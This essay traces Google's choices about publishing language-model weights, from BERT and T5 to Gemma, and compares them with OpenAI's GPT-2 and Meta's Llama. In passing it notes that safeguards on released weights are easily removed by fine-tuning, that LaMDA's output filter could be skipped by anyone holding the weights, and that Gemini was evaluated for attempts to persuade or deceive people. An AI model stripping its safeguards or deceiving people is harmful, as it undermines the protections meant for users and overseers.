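# Google's release of language-model weights, from BERT to Gemma

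## BERT, T5 and Flan-T5: models released with their weights

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict missing words or the next word. The model stores what it learns in its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts little by little. Researchers call each number a parameter and usually describe a model's size by how many parameters it has. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run or change the model without asking the company that trained it.

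Google released the weights of BERT in 2018 and T5 about a year later, but withheld those of its largest models from 2020 to 2022. In February 2024 it began a new family of downloadable models, Gemma.

### What a developer can share

A developer can publish a paper describing how a model works and how well it scored, offer hosted access to the model, or release its weights. Hosted access means that people use the model on the developer's own servers through a demo, a product or an API (a programming interface). A developer can publish a paper without letting outsiders use the model, or sell access for years without releasing the weights. A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights, and closed if the developer keeps them, however many people use it.

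Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, divides access more finely, into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud or API, downloadable, and fully open. The difference between the last two matters for Google's releases. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) explains that a downloadable model usually comes with its weights and architecture while some other parts stay private, whereas a fully open one comes with everything, including the training data. Google released BERT, T5 and Flan-T5 under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that lets people use, change and pass on a model for any purpose.

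A developer that hosts a model keeps control of it. If people start using the model to do harm, the developer can add a filter, block an account or shut the model down, and the change reaches every user at once. Released weights are a file that people can copy, and the copies keep working even if the developer deletes the original. The file for the largest version of T5, on Hugging Face's *t5-11b* page, takes up 45.2 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop's drive.

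*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, counts the permanence of a release among their main risks, along with the ease of removing safeguards by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new data to change what it does). CFG, a European think tank, notes that removing them takes little skill or money, and that thousands of versions without safeguards are already on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Permanence also appeals to researchers, because nobody can take away a model their work depends on. But it means that a company can't reverse a decision to release a model, as it could a decision to withhold one.

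### BERT

BERT addressed a shortage of labelled data. *Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018), Google's announcement of 2 November 2018, explained that most language tasks had only a few thousand to a few hundred thousand human-labelled examples, while neural networks do much better with millions. Google therefore trained a general model on unlabelled text, which is plentiful. Anyone could then fine-tune that model on a small labelled dataset for a particular job, such as answering questions or judging whether a review is positive.

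Earlier models mostly processed text in one direction, predicting each word from the ones before it. Using context from both sides should help, because the meaning of a word like "bank" can depend on what follows, but it can also indirectly reveal to the network the word it is supposed to predict. BERT avoided this problem by training on text with some words hidden and predicting them from the words on both sides. *Contextual Word Representations with BERT and Other Pre-trained Language Models*, a set of lecture slides by Devlin, gives the details. The model had to predict 15% of the words. Hiding fewer made training require too much computation, and hiding more left too little context. Of the chosen words, 80% were replaced with a blank marker, 10% were replaced with a random word, and 10% were left unchanged. The marker wasn't used for all of them because it never appears during fine-tuning.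 BERT was also trained to predict whether one sentence actually followed another.

BERT's training text came from Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and a collection of books (800 million words). Training took four days on 16 or 64 TPUs, the chips Google designs for machine learning. BERT came in two sizes, with 110 million and 340 million parameters, and Google released the code and weights for both. Its stated purpose was to let anyone in the world train their own top-level question-answering system in about 30 minutes on a single Cloud TPU, which Google rents out, or in a few hours on one GPU, the more common kind of chip. Devlin and Chang expected that most researchers would never need to repeat the four-day training.

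On SQuAD, a test in which a system finds the answer to a question in a passage, BERT reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 93.2%. The previous best was 91.6%, and people scored 91.2%. BERT's score came from an ensemble, several models combined, so someone adapting a single model on one chip in half an hour shouldn't have expected to quite match it. BERT also raised the record on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, by 7.6 percentage points.

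Devlin and Chang did not mention misuse. They named Google's chips, "Cloud TPUs", as the missing piece that had made the method work so well, and ended by pointing readers to a practice notebook for fine-tuning BERT on them. They never gave a commercial reason for the release, and the weights also ran on chips that Google didn't sell, but it is easy to infer a commercial motive because some of the people who downloaded BERT would go on to rent TPUs.

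Devlin listed the release as one reason for BERT's success. He gave most of the credit to a small, self-contained codebase, well-documented code, examples that ran at the push of a button, and good support "for the first few months". This is the judgement of one of BERT's creators, and there was no private BERT to compare it with, but it fits what happened next. Researchers at the University of Washington and Facebook trained BERT for longer and on more data, and called the result RoBERTa. They found that longer training alone improved the model, so Google learned something about BERT from a competitor. In March 2020 Google added 24 smaller versions, which *Smaller BERT Models* (2020) describes as meant for places with limited computing power.

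BERT was not fully open, though. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *BERT* entry, the book collection used to train BERT is no longer available. This makes it hard to rebuild the model from the same text, although anyone can still run it.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

Three months later, on 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. Unlike Google, it withheld the full model's weights. It also withheld the dataset and training code, and published only a much smaller version of the model. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abusive posts.

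OpenAI was openly unsure about the decision, which it called an experiment, and admitted that some researchers could reproduce the work anyway. It hoped to gain time for discussion. In May 2019 it named the approach "staged release", meaning the release of a family of models step by step, with time in between to watch for harm. It released a medium model of about 350 million parameters that month and one of 774 million in August. By then, OpenAI reported, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It released the full model about nine months after the first announcement.

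OpenAI collected evidence both for and against releasing the full GPT-2 model. When a team at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, the medium model got 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI counted the small final increase in favour of release. However, a center on extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector, which it built on RoBERTa, a model that grew out of BERT, caught about 95% of the full model's text, and OpenAI considered that too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. It would be a mistake to rely on that too heavily, because a lab can see little of what people do with weights on their own machines, and OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

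Critics objected from the start to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described GPT-2 as one of a line of ever larger models that included BERT, and called the refusal to share it the only unusual part of the announcement. EFF, the digital rights group, did not say whether withholding the model was right, but criticized OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

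Google may have been so relaxed about releasing BERT because the model couldn't write paragraphs, as GPT-2 could. BERT-style models can only label a text or pick out a stretch of it, which is of little use to a spammer. No one at Google gave this as the reason, and the company's next big release could generate text.

### T5

T5, short for Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer, treats every language task as turning one piece of text into another. Given an instruction such as "summarize:" followed by an article, the model writes a summary. If the task is to rate how similar two sentences are, it writes the number as text. So many training methods had appeared since BERT that it was hard to tell which ones mattered. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) used this common format to compare dozens of them on equal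 terms.

The European Open Source AI Index dates T5 to October 2019, and Google announced it on its research blog on 24 February 2020. Google released the weights of all five sizes: Small, Base, Large, and versions with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The largest had about seven times as many parameters as GPT-2 and more than thirty times as many as the larger BERT model.

Google also shared more with T5 than it had with BERT by publishing the training data, a cleaned-up crawl of the web of about 750 gigabytes. The cleaning removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscene terms. Raffel and colleagues explained the filters in terms of usefulness rather than safety, saying that offensive language and stray computer code were unlikely to help with the tasks they were studying.

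The T5 team released its models because pre-trained models are most valuable where labelled data is scarce, and it wanted people with little data to have them. Roberts and Raffel (2020) added in the blog announcement, *Exploring Transfer Learning with T5*, that Google provided the code and models so that others could extend and reproduce the results. Most people could not have reproduced them from scratch, because the team trained on parts of machines that each held 1,024 TPUs.

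A year after OpenAI's warning, Roberts and Raffel praised GPT-2's realistic text and the creative applications people had built on it. They then showed T5 doing something similar, filling a gap in a sentence about peanut butter with anything from one word to a rambling passage, and called the results "quite realistic". They did not discuss spam, fake news or releasing the model in stages.

Google's researchers gave reasons for sharing T5 but discussed none against it. One possible reason is that the debate over releasing models had moved on, since OpenAI had by then released the full GPT-2 and reported no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI also noted that larger language models had come out since August 2019. It named none, though T5 fits the date. Another possible reason is that T5's basic training suits filling gaps in text better than writing at length. Both are guesses about what the researchers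 thought.

### Flan-T5 and the model that stayed inside

In October 2022 Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google presented *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, which applied instruction tuning to both T5 and PaLM. This method fine-tunes a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that it learns to follow new ones. The resulting models were Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM. PaLM was far bigger than T5, with 540 billion parameters, and Google had not released its weights.

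Google released the weights of Flan-T5 but not those of Flan-PaLM. T5X's *Models* page, the list of public models for Google's T5 software, includes five sizes of Flan-T5, described as released with the paper, and no Flan-PaLM. Tay, one of the Google researchers involved, also mentions the release of T5 models up to 11 billion parameters in a personal post, *A New Open Source Flan 20B with UL2*. Hugging Face's *flan-t5-xxl* (2022) page shows that the largest was uploaded on 21 October 2022. In *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute*, a post on Google's blog that November, Wei and Tay (2022) described Flan-PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters but did not mention releasing it or explain why Google would not.

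The public models were good for their size. According to T5X, the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 beat the ordinary 62-billion PaLM on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Google had also released UL2, a 20-billion model, earlier in 2022, and Tay later reported that its Flan version averaged 49.1, against 49.9 for the 62-billion Flan-PaLM. The gap to the largest PaLM was much greater. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, Wei and Tay reported 75.4% for a 540-billion PaLM with Flan and some additional training. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) measured 52.4% for the 3-billion Flan-T5 in *The Flan Collection*. The gap was large, but its exact size means little because the scores come from different ways of prompting and Flan-T5 had a larger version.

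Google was thus still releasing its smaller models while it withheld its most capable ones, but the division was not strictly by size. T5X also lists a public Switch Transformer with 1.6 trillion parameters, about three times as many as PaLM, although a model of that design uses only a small part of its parameters on any given word. Longpre and colleagues mark ExT5, a variant no bigger than T5, as not public.

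On 1 February 2023, Longpre and Roberts (2023) announced in Google's blog post *The Flan Collection* that the instruction data and methods behind Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM were public, in the hope of speeding up research. In their paper, Longpre and colleagues complained that leading work increasingly relied on private data, and they named OpenAI's GPT-3 as an example. Outside labs could now repeat Google's instruction tuning, but they could not apply it to PaLM because they did not have the model. For the largest PaLM, instruction tuning had taken only 0.2% of the computing used in the original training.

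## Meena, LaMDA and PaLM: models described but withheld, 2020 to 2022

Google announced a chatbot called Meena less than a month before it announced T5 on its research blog, but it did not release Meena's weights. Over the next two years it announced LaMDA, a much larger chatbot, and PaLM, an even larger general-purpose model, and withheld their weights too. Google published detailed descriptions of all three models.

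### Meena

*Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) presented Meena as a chatbot that could talk about almost any subject, unlike the narrow assistants of the time. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 341 gigabytes of public social media conversations.

Google tested how well Meena talked by having crowd workers chat with it and with several rival bots. The workers judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but is not specific, because it would fit dozens of other conversations. Each bot's score, called the Sensibleness and Specificity Average, is the average of the percentage of its replies that make sense and the percentage that are specific.

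The second question stops a bot from scoring well with bland replies. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) tested a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters judged 70% of its replies sensible, against 62% for DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft. But none of its replies were specific, so it scored 35% overall, while DialoGPT scored 51%.

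On a test of whether replies were sensible and specific, Meena scored 79% and people scored 86%. The human figure came from 100 conversations between Google volunteers. 97% of what they said made sense, so they lost most of their points for being vague. Meena came close to the human score, but that score was not especially high. The test did not cover safety, so a hateful reply could get full marks if it was sensible and specific.

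Adiwardana and Luong wrote that Google was not releasing a demo of Meena for now because of challenges with "safety and bias". Google was still weighing the risks and benefits of releasing the weights, and might do so "in the coming months" to help research. This order was strange, because anyone with the weights could have built a demo. Google may have been considering a release to selected researchers, but it didn't explain.

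Google apparently never released Meena's weights. The Meena team wanted to release the chatbot, even if only in a limited form as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, according to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a 2023 Wall Street Journal report republished by Fox Business. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on Meena until 2020, said that Google's leaders refused because the chatbot didn't meet the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness. A Google spokesman said that the chatbot had been through many reviews and that Google had barred wider releases "for various reasons over the years". The team kept working on the chatbot and renamed it LaMDA.

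Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had announced the AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to use AI to pick out possible drone targets. The seven principles included avoiding unfair bias and building and testing AI for safety. They were broad and left a lot to the judgement of whoever applied them. Google released T5's weights under the same principles, so they did not rule out releasing weights as such.

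T5 also shows that size alone did not decide what Google released. The largest T5 had more than four times as many parameters as Meena, and the second largest also had slightly more. A likelier reason for withholding Meena is that it was a chatbot trained on social media conversations and ready for the public to talk to, whereas T5 was mainly a tool for researchers to adapt. Google never made this comparison.

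Microsoft had similar worries about DialoGPT but released its weights. Clark noted in *Import AI*, a newsletter on AI research, that Microsoft had announced the model without a chat interface to limit casual misuse. Adiwardana and colleagues ran the released weights to compare DialoGPT with Meena. Microsoft's researchers could not have tested Meena in return, because Google had put only a set of sample conversations online.

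### LaMDA

Google unveiled LaMDA at its annual conference in May 2021, where Pichai played two recorded conversations in which the model answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper airplane. Google's announcement, *LaMDA*, warned that language models can absorb biases, mirror hateful speech and repeat misleading information. It added that people could misuse a model even if its developers had carefully checked the training text. Google called compliance with its AI Principles the most important question about its technologies. The company also pointed to free tools it had made for analysing models, although outsiders could not run them on LaMDA.

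Some critics doubted that Google took these risks as seriously as it claimed. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google, said in late 2020 that the company had fired her. By her account, she had refused to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA, then complained about it in an email to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. After the LaMDA announcement, Emily Bender, one of her co-authors, said that Google had fired two of the paper's authors. In remarks carried by The Verge Today, she argued that if Google was really facing the issues they raised, it had deliberately deprived itself of "highly relevant expertise". The dispute makes Google's stated concern harder to trust, but it doesn't show that the concern was insincere.

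Google's researchers described the model fully in the paper *LaMDA* in January 2022. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. Making the model bigger improved its conversation but did little for its safety. That makes sense, because a model that learns to predict the next word also learns from the nasty text in its training data.

The researchers therefore added a separate round of safety training:

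1. Crowd workers held 8,000 conversations with LaMDA. They talked naturally in some, raised sensitive topics in others, and tried to provoke unsafe replies in the rest.
2. Other workers checked each reply against a list of safety objectives. A reply counted as safe if at least two out of three workers found no violation of each objective.
3. The researchers trained LaMDA to predict these ratings, so that the same model could both write replies and judge them.
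4. In use, LaMDA produces several possible replies, discards any with too low a predicted safety score, and sends the best of the rest. Making sense counts for three times as much in this ranking as being specific or interesting.

Google also trained LaMDA to look things up. In one example, a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. The basic model's reply was that she had inspired the painter Miró, although he had been active since 1918 and her first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s. After two searches, the full system's reply left out this claim and instead included her work in Japanese flower arrangement, with a link. Overall, known sources supported 73.2% of the replies that made factual claims.

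The training clearly improved safety, but LaMDA still scored far below the crowd workers who answered the same prompts. The *LaMDA* paper also acknowledged that its testers mostly found common problems and missed rare ones, and that its safety objectives suited American society in particular. Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022), a blog post about the paper, called the safety measure "very early work". These statements are good evidence that the problems were real, because Google published them ten months before ChatGPT, when it had much less need to explain why it had no public chatbot.

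The design of the safety filter also gives a reason to host LaMDA rather than release it, though the researchers didn't discuss this. The filter worked on replies that LaMDA had already written, so anyone with the weights could have skipped it. They would also have had to supply their own search system. Some of the safety training would have stayed in the weights, because the researchers had trained LaMDA on 800,000 turns of conversation that passed its filters. Still, a downloaded LaMDA could easily have been less safe and less accurate than the one on Google's servers.

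Google did let a few outsiders use LaMDA, by inviting several authors to try Wordcraft, a writing assistant built from it. Some found Wordcraft useful for research, asking it for a verb for what fireflies do or for rabbit breeds and their magical qualities. It was worse at writing, and produced clichés and some gender bias. The novelist Robin Sloan found it of little use, but thought Google was being "thoughtful and cautious".

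Google may have come close to releasing LaMDA more widely. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired in 2022 after he published conversations with LaMDA and claimed it was sentient, said that the company had considered releasing a version at its conference that May. He said it dropped the idea when his conclusions caused controversy inside the company. Google has said that his concerns lacked merit. Lemoine is the only source for the cancelled release, and he was not a neutral observer.

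Two of LaMDA's creators left Google after failing to persuade it to release the chatbot. Daniel De Freitas had started it as a side project, and Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the Transformer (the design behind most modern language models), joined him later. Fox Business reports that they asked Google to give outside researchers access, to build the chatbot into Google Assistant, and later to open a public demo. The Assistant team ran experiments, but executives would not agree to a public demo. Pichai personally asked the two men to stay, without promising a release. In late 2021 they left and founded Character, a company whose chatbots play well-known figures such as Socrates. Shazeer later said that they thought they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup". He returned to Google in 2024 and left again in June 2026 for OpenAI, Fortune (2026) reported.

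De Freitas and Shazeer reportedly wanted people to be able to use LaMDA, but nobody describes them as asking Google to publish the model's weights.

### PaLM

PaLM, which Google announced on 4 April 2022, was a general language model rather than a chatbot, and Google later turned it into Flan-PaLM. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) reported that it beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 English language tasks. It could also solve 58% of a set of school maths problems and explain jokes it had never seen before. Google trained it on 6,144 of its own chips.

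In the announcement's section on ethics, Narang and Chowdhery noted that researchers had found various risks in models trained on web text. They pointed to documentation and tests for bias in the accompanying paper, and said that guardrails against malicious use were still a subject of research. They didn't say whether Google would release the weights, or why it wouldn't, and Google did not cite these ethical concerns as its reason for keeping PaLM closed.

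Some researchers criticised Google for withholding PaLM. Slator, a language-industry news site, collected several reactions in its article *Google Pathways Language Model*. Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of large language models, called PaLM "a step back" for AI and complained of cherry-picked results and "No access for scientific community". The neuroscientist Nathan Whitmore asked what the point was of developing such models if people could never widely use or study them.

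Marcus was partly right about the evidence. Google illustrated its announcement with PaLM explaining a joke about a whale, but outsiders had no access to the model and could not check how often it explained jokes correctly. Google did also publish scores on hundreds of tasks, so it offered far more evidence than a few good examples.

One practical objection to releasing PaLM is that hardly anyone could have run it. Its file would take up about 2.2 terabytes, an estimate scaled up from the file size of the largest T5. But size can't be the whole reason Google withheld PaLM, because it had released the even larger Switch Transformer and withheld a version of Flan-PaLM that was smaller than the largest T5.

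Google's decision to withhold PaLM is the hardest of the three to explain. Meena and LaMDA were built to chat with the public, so Google had an obvious reason to worry about offensive replies. PaLM's announcement, like T5's, was mostly about research results, and Google had released T5's weights.

### Why Google held back

Google, journalists and the US government have each explained the company's caution, but they were nearly always talking about demos and products, so their explanations are only limited evidence of why it withheld weights. If Google thought a chatbot was too risky to host, even though it could add filters or switch it off, it presumably thought the weights were too risky to publish. But Google could have fixed every problem with a demo and still withheld the weights, for instance to stop competitors from using them.

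Google's explanation is that the models weren't safe or accurate enough. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, told the Associated Press in November 2022 that Google did not want to let people "produce stuff en masse without any controls" (O'Brien, 2023, *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*). Ghahramani didn't mention weights, but the remark fits released weights rather well, because a hosted chatbot always has some controls.

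Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, gave a similar reason in October 2023 while testifying in the government's antitrust case against Google. He said it was "not quite yet responsible" to put the technology in front of users, because of concerns about "factuality and toxicity". In April 2026, Pichai was still saying that Google had built such chatbots early and withheld them over quality and safety, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026).

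Raghavan and Pichai both had reasons to present the delay as responsible. Raghavan was defending Google in court, and Pichai was answering the charge that Google had missed the early wave of chatbots. But their explanation matches what Google wrote about Meena in 2020, and data in the LaMDA paper support it.

The main problem with this explanation is how quickly Google changed course. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out, and released it in March. Google said it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products, and that with so much excitement it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Google's own preview of Bard contained factual errors, so the models had hardly become reliable in the meantime.

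A defender of Google could reply that the marginal risk of a release had fallen, since one more chatbot adds less risk once millions of people are using ChatGPT. Ghahramani hinted at something like this when he said it wouldn't be responsible for Google "to be the people driving that", suggesting that part of the objection was to going first. This would make the reversal consistent with a real concern for safety, although the argument is also convenient for a company that has just fallen behind.

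Another explanation is that Google was protecting its reputation and its income from search. Current and former employees told the Wall Street Journal that years of controversy had left executives wary of the damage public AI demos could do to both. Google's parent company, Alphabet, got most of its nearly $283 billion in 2022 revenue from search advertising. A Microsoft chatbot had praised Hitler in 2016, and users might not have forgiven Google if its chatbot had done the same.

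Google has admitted that concern for its reputation was one reason for its caution. At a staff meeting in December 2022, which 9to5Google (2022) described from CNBC's reporting, employees asked whether the company was falling behind. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI work, answered that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", as Entrepreneur quoted him. The evidence that Google was also protecting its revenue comes from what insiders told reporters. That motive is hard to separate from concern about accuracy, because a search company's wrong answers harm both its users and its business.

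The US Justice Department went further, claiming in its antitrust case that Google was well ahead in generative AI and chose not to release it sooner for fear of losing its search monopoly. The government had to show harm to consumers, and deliberately delaying a new technology would be one kind of harm, according to Alba and Nylen (2023) in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*. The department's main evidence was how quickly Google released AI tools after Microsoft partnered with OpenAI.

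I find this the weakest of the explanations.

The speed shows that Google could launch a chatbot, but not why it had waited. Google had also helped potential rivals by publishing the Transformer in 2017, releasing T5's weights, and explaining in papers how it built Meena and LaMDA. A company trying to suppress the technology would have kept more of this private. Withholding the weights of its best models would fit the government's theory, but the government's argument was about search products, and Alba and Nylen report nothing about weights.

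Dean has suggested that Google didn't see how much people would want chatbots, although the theory also assumes that it did. In *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, a February 2025 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he recalled that Google employees stuck at home during the pandemic enjoyed chatting with Meena over lunch. He said Google judged such systems by the standards of search, where the answer should ideally be right every time, and they fell well short. They also produced offensive responses. Google didn't fully appreciate how useful they could be for jobs that nobody would give a search engine, like summarizing a text or drafting a note to a vet.

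Dean's account is believable partly because it is a little embarrassing for Google. But De Freitas and Shazeer, who built Google's own chatbot, had told colleagues at the company years earlier that chatbots would revolutionize internet search.

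## PaLM 2, Gemini and the pressure from Meta's Llama

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google made its language models much more widely available but disclosed less about how it built them. During 2023 it launched a chatbot, gave outside developers access to its models and built them into more than 25 products and features. It also began to hold back research papers, which it had continued to publish even while withholding weights. Meta, the owner of Facebook, was becoming more open with Llama, a family of models whose weights first became public by accident and were later released deliberately.

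### Papers after products

In February 2023 Jeff Dean told Google's research division to hold off sharing its work outside the company. He said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. Researchers could now publish a paper only after Google had turned the findings into a product. The Washington Post reported this in May, citing two anonymous people with knowledge of the meeting, and Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World* carries an extract.

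That reason is competitive, and none of the reported remarks concern safety. OpenAI was also becoming more secretive, but its co-founder Ilya Sutskever defended this on safety grounds. According to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, he told The Verge that OpenAI had been "wrong" to share its research so widely, because it makes no sense to open-source something that will become extremely powerful. Fox Business suggests fear of copyright claims over training text as another possible motive for secrecy, but doesn't attribute it to anyone at Google.

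Dean had a point, since OpenAI built its GPT models on the Transformer, which Google had described in 2017. But Google's publishing doesn't explain why OpenAI released a public chatbot first, because Google had the same papers and many of the people who wrote them.

The policy applied to papers, not weights. But if Google no longer wanted OpenAI to read about its best work straight away, it had an even stronger reason to withhold the weights, because a paper only helps a competitor build a model, while the weights are the finished model.

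### Bard and PaLM 2

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023. The chatbot ran on LaMDA, which Google had kept from the public since 2021, and it went first to "trusted testers", Fortune (2023) reported. In March, Google gave a small group of developers private access to the PaLM API. On 11 May, James and Tokumine (2023) announced in *PaLM API & MakerSuite moving into public preview* that any developer in the United States could sign up to test it for free. Early users included Wendy's, which used it to help customers order from a talking menu. Google could offer both the chatbot and the API without releasing any weights.

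By then the API ran on a new model, PaLM 2, which came in four sizes. Google's *Introducing PaLM 2* (2023) names them Gecko, Otter, Bison and Unicorn, but gives no parameter counts. It says Gecko could run on a phone without an internet connection. TechCrunch noted that the only technical details Google offered at launch were the chips and software it had used.

Google disclosed much less about PaLM 2 than it had about the first PaLM a year earlier, when it published the number of parameters and even the number of chips. About the model's scale, the technical report said only that the largest version was significantly smaller than the largest PaLM and took more computing to train. It also said in general terms that Google had scaled the model and its training data in proportion, used text in more languages and updated the design.

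About a week later, CNBC reported the missing numbers, according to Computing's *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors*. CNBC said that PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and that Google had trained it on 3.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens.

Those figures would be useful to a competitor. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so PaLM 2 took about 7.3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly three times as many as PaLM. The figures also show that Google raised the number of training tokens per parameter from about 1.4 for PaLM to more than ten for PaLM 2. Anyone planning a large training run has to choose that ratio, and a bad choice wastes a lot of money.

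Google gave two reasons for saying so little. Zoubin Ghahramani told reporters that the parameter count was "not really a useful way of thinking about the capabilities of models". Computing reports that both Google and OpenAI cited competition when they declined to give details. Ghahramani was right that a smaller model can be better, as PaLM 2 showed, but that is not a reason to keep the number secret. Competition explains the secrecy better, and Dean had given his staff the same reason in February.

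### Gemini

Google announced Gemini in December 2023. It came from Google DeepMind, the lab Google had formed that spring by merging its two main AI research teams. Of its three versions, Ultra was the most capable, Pro was cheaper to run, and Nano was small enough for phones. The public could use Gemini through Bard, which Google soon renamed Gemini, and through a more powerful service called Gemini Advanced. Developers could use it through Google AI Studio and Vertex AI, part of Google's cloud business. Google did not offer the weights of any version for download.

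The technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives parameter counts for the two versions of Nano, 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion, but not for Pro or Ultra. Google had published the exact number of chips it used for PaLM, but for Ultra it mentioned only "a large fleet". The training data came from web documents, books, code, images, audio and video, in unstated amounts.

Google was more forthcoming about Gemini's test results. Ultra scored 90.04% on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, just above the 89.8% that the test's creators estimated for human experts. To get that score, Google had the model work through each question many times and took the most common answer if enough attempts agreed.

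Google gave no reason for withholding the weights, and there is no obvious one in its safety test results. Ultra could solve entry-level hacking challenges but struggled with those that needed longer planning. Attempts to persuade or deceive people had mixed results. The testers thought the models were unlikely to provide information about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons that would lead to catastrophic harm.

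Google didn't make this reasonable argument for withholding Ultra: it ran these tests on models with their safety training intact and, as with LaMDA, a downloaded copy could have been less safe than the hosted one.

These reasons apply less clearly to Nano, whose weights Google also withheld. Both versions were much smaller than the largest T5, whose weights Google had released four years earlier, and were meant to run on people's own devices. Google made Nano by distillation, training a small model to imitate larger ones. It may not have wanted competitors to study even a small imitation of its best models, but this is a guess.

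### The Llama leak and the "no moat" memo

Meta announced Llama on 24 February 2023, less than three weeks after Google announced Bard. Its four versions had between 7 and 65 billion parameters and were very capable for their size because Meta had trained them on an unusually large amount of text. Meta published the code but gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, and did not allow commercial use. Within a week the weights had leaked, and anyone could download them.

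Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, thought the leak had changed everything. In early April he circulated a memo inside the company arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", the investor Warren Buffett's word for a lasting advantage over competitors. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* in the newsletter of their research firm, SemiAnalysis. They stressed that it was one employee's opinion, not Google's, and said they disagreed with it. Daniel (2023) named Sernau as the memo's author in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*.

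Sernau listed what hobbyists and universities had done with Llama in a few weeks. By 12 March someone had it running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer. A day later Stanford released Alpaca, a version trained to follow instructions, and a programmer showed how to do similar training within hours on a single graphics card.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, made this cheap. A model's weights are large grids of numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in them. LoRA leaves each original grid unchanged and learns a correction to it, the product of two much thinner grids. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, a full correction has about 16.8 million numbers. Two thin grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, have 65,536 in total, or 256 times fewer. People can also share the correction as a small file without passing on Meta's weights.

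From this Sernau argued, roughly, as follows:

1. Outsiders had almost caught up with Google at a tiny fraction of the cost. They were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.
2. They would keep gaining, because small models are quick to improve. A LoRA correction took less than a day to train, and people could add new ones on top of old ones. Retraining a giant model from scratch threw such improvements away.
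3. Customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one without restrictions was about as good.
4. Secrecy would not protect Google's lead, because its researchers regularly left for other companies and took their knowledge with them.
5. Keeping control of a model did not prevent misuse either, since anyone with bad intentions could pick a free model instead.
6. The company whose model everyone builds on gets their improvements for nothing. Meta was now in that position, as Google had been with Android and Chrome.

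He concluded that Google should publish the weights of its small models and accept some loss of control over them. Dean had told researchers almost the opposite two months earlier.

The evidence that outsiders had caught up was thin. Sernau claimed that the best of their models were "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". One of his examples was Vicuna. Its makers had trained it on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, and copying a good closed model is easier than overtaking it. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 judge its answers, a method that Sernau himself called suspect. Another example was Koala, a chatbot from Berkeley. People preferred Koala to ChatGPT, or had no preference, more than half the time. But this counts every tie in Koala's favour, and ChatGPT would have done even better by the same measure.

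Google's largest models did not fall behind that year. The biggest version of Llama 2, Meta's next model, scored about 69% on MMLU, well below Gemini Ultra's 90%, although part of the difference came from Google's more elaborate prompting. Customers also kept paying Google, whose cloud revenue was growing by 82% in July 2026, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). That figure covers much more than language models, but it suggests that free models had not ruined Google's business.

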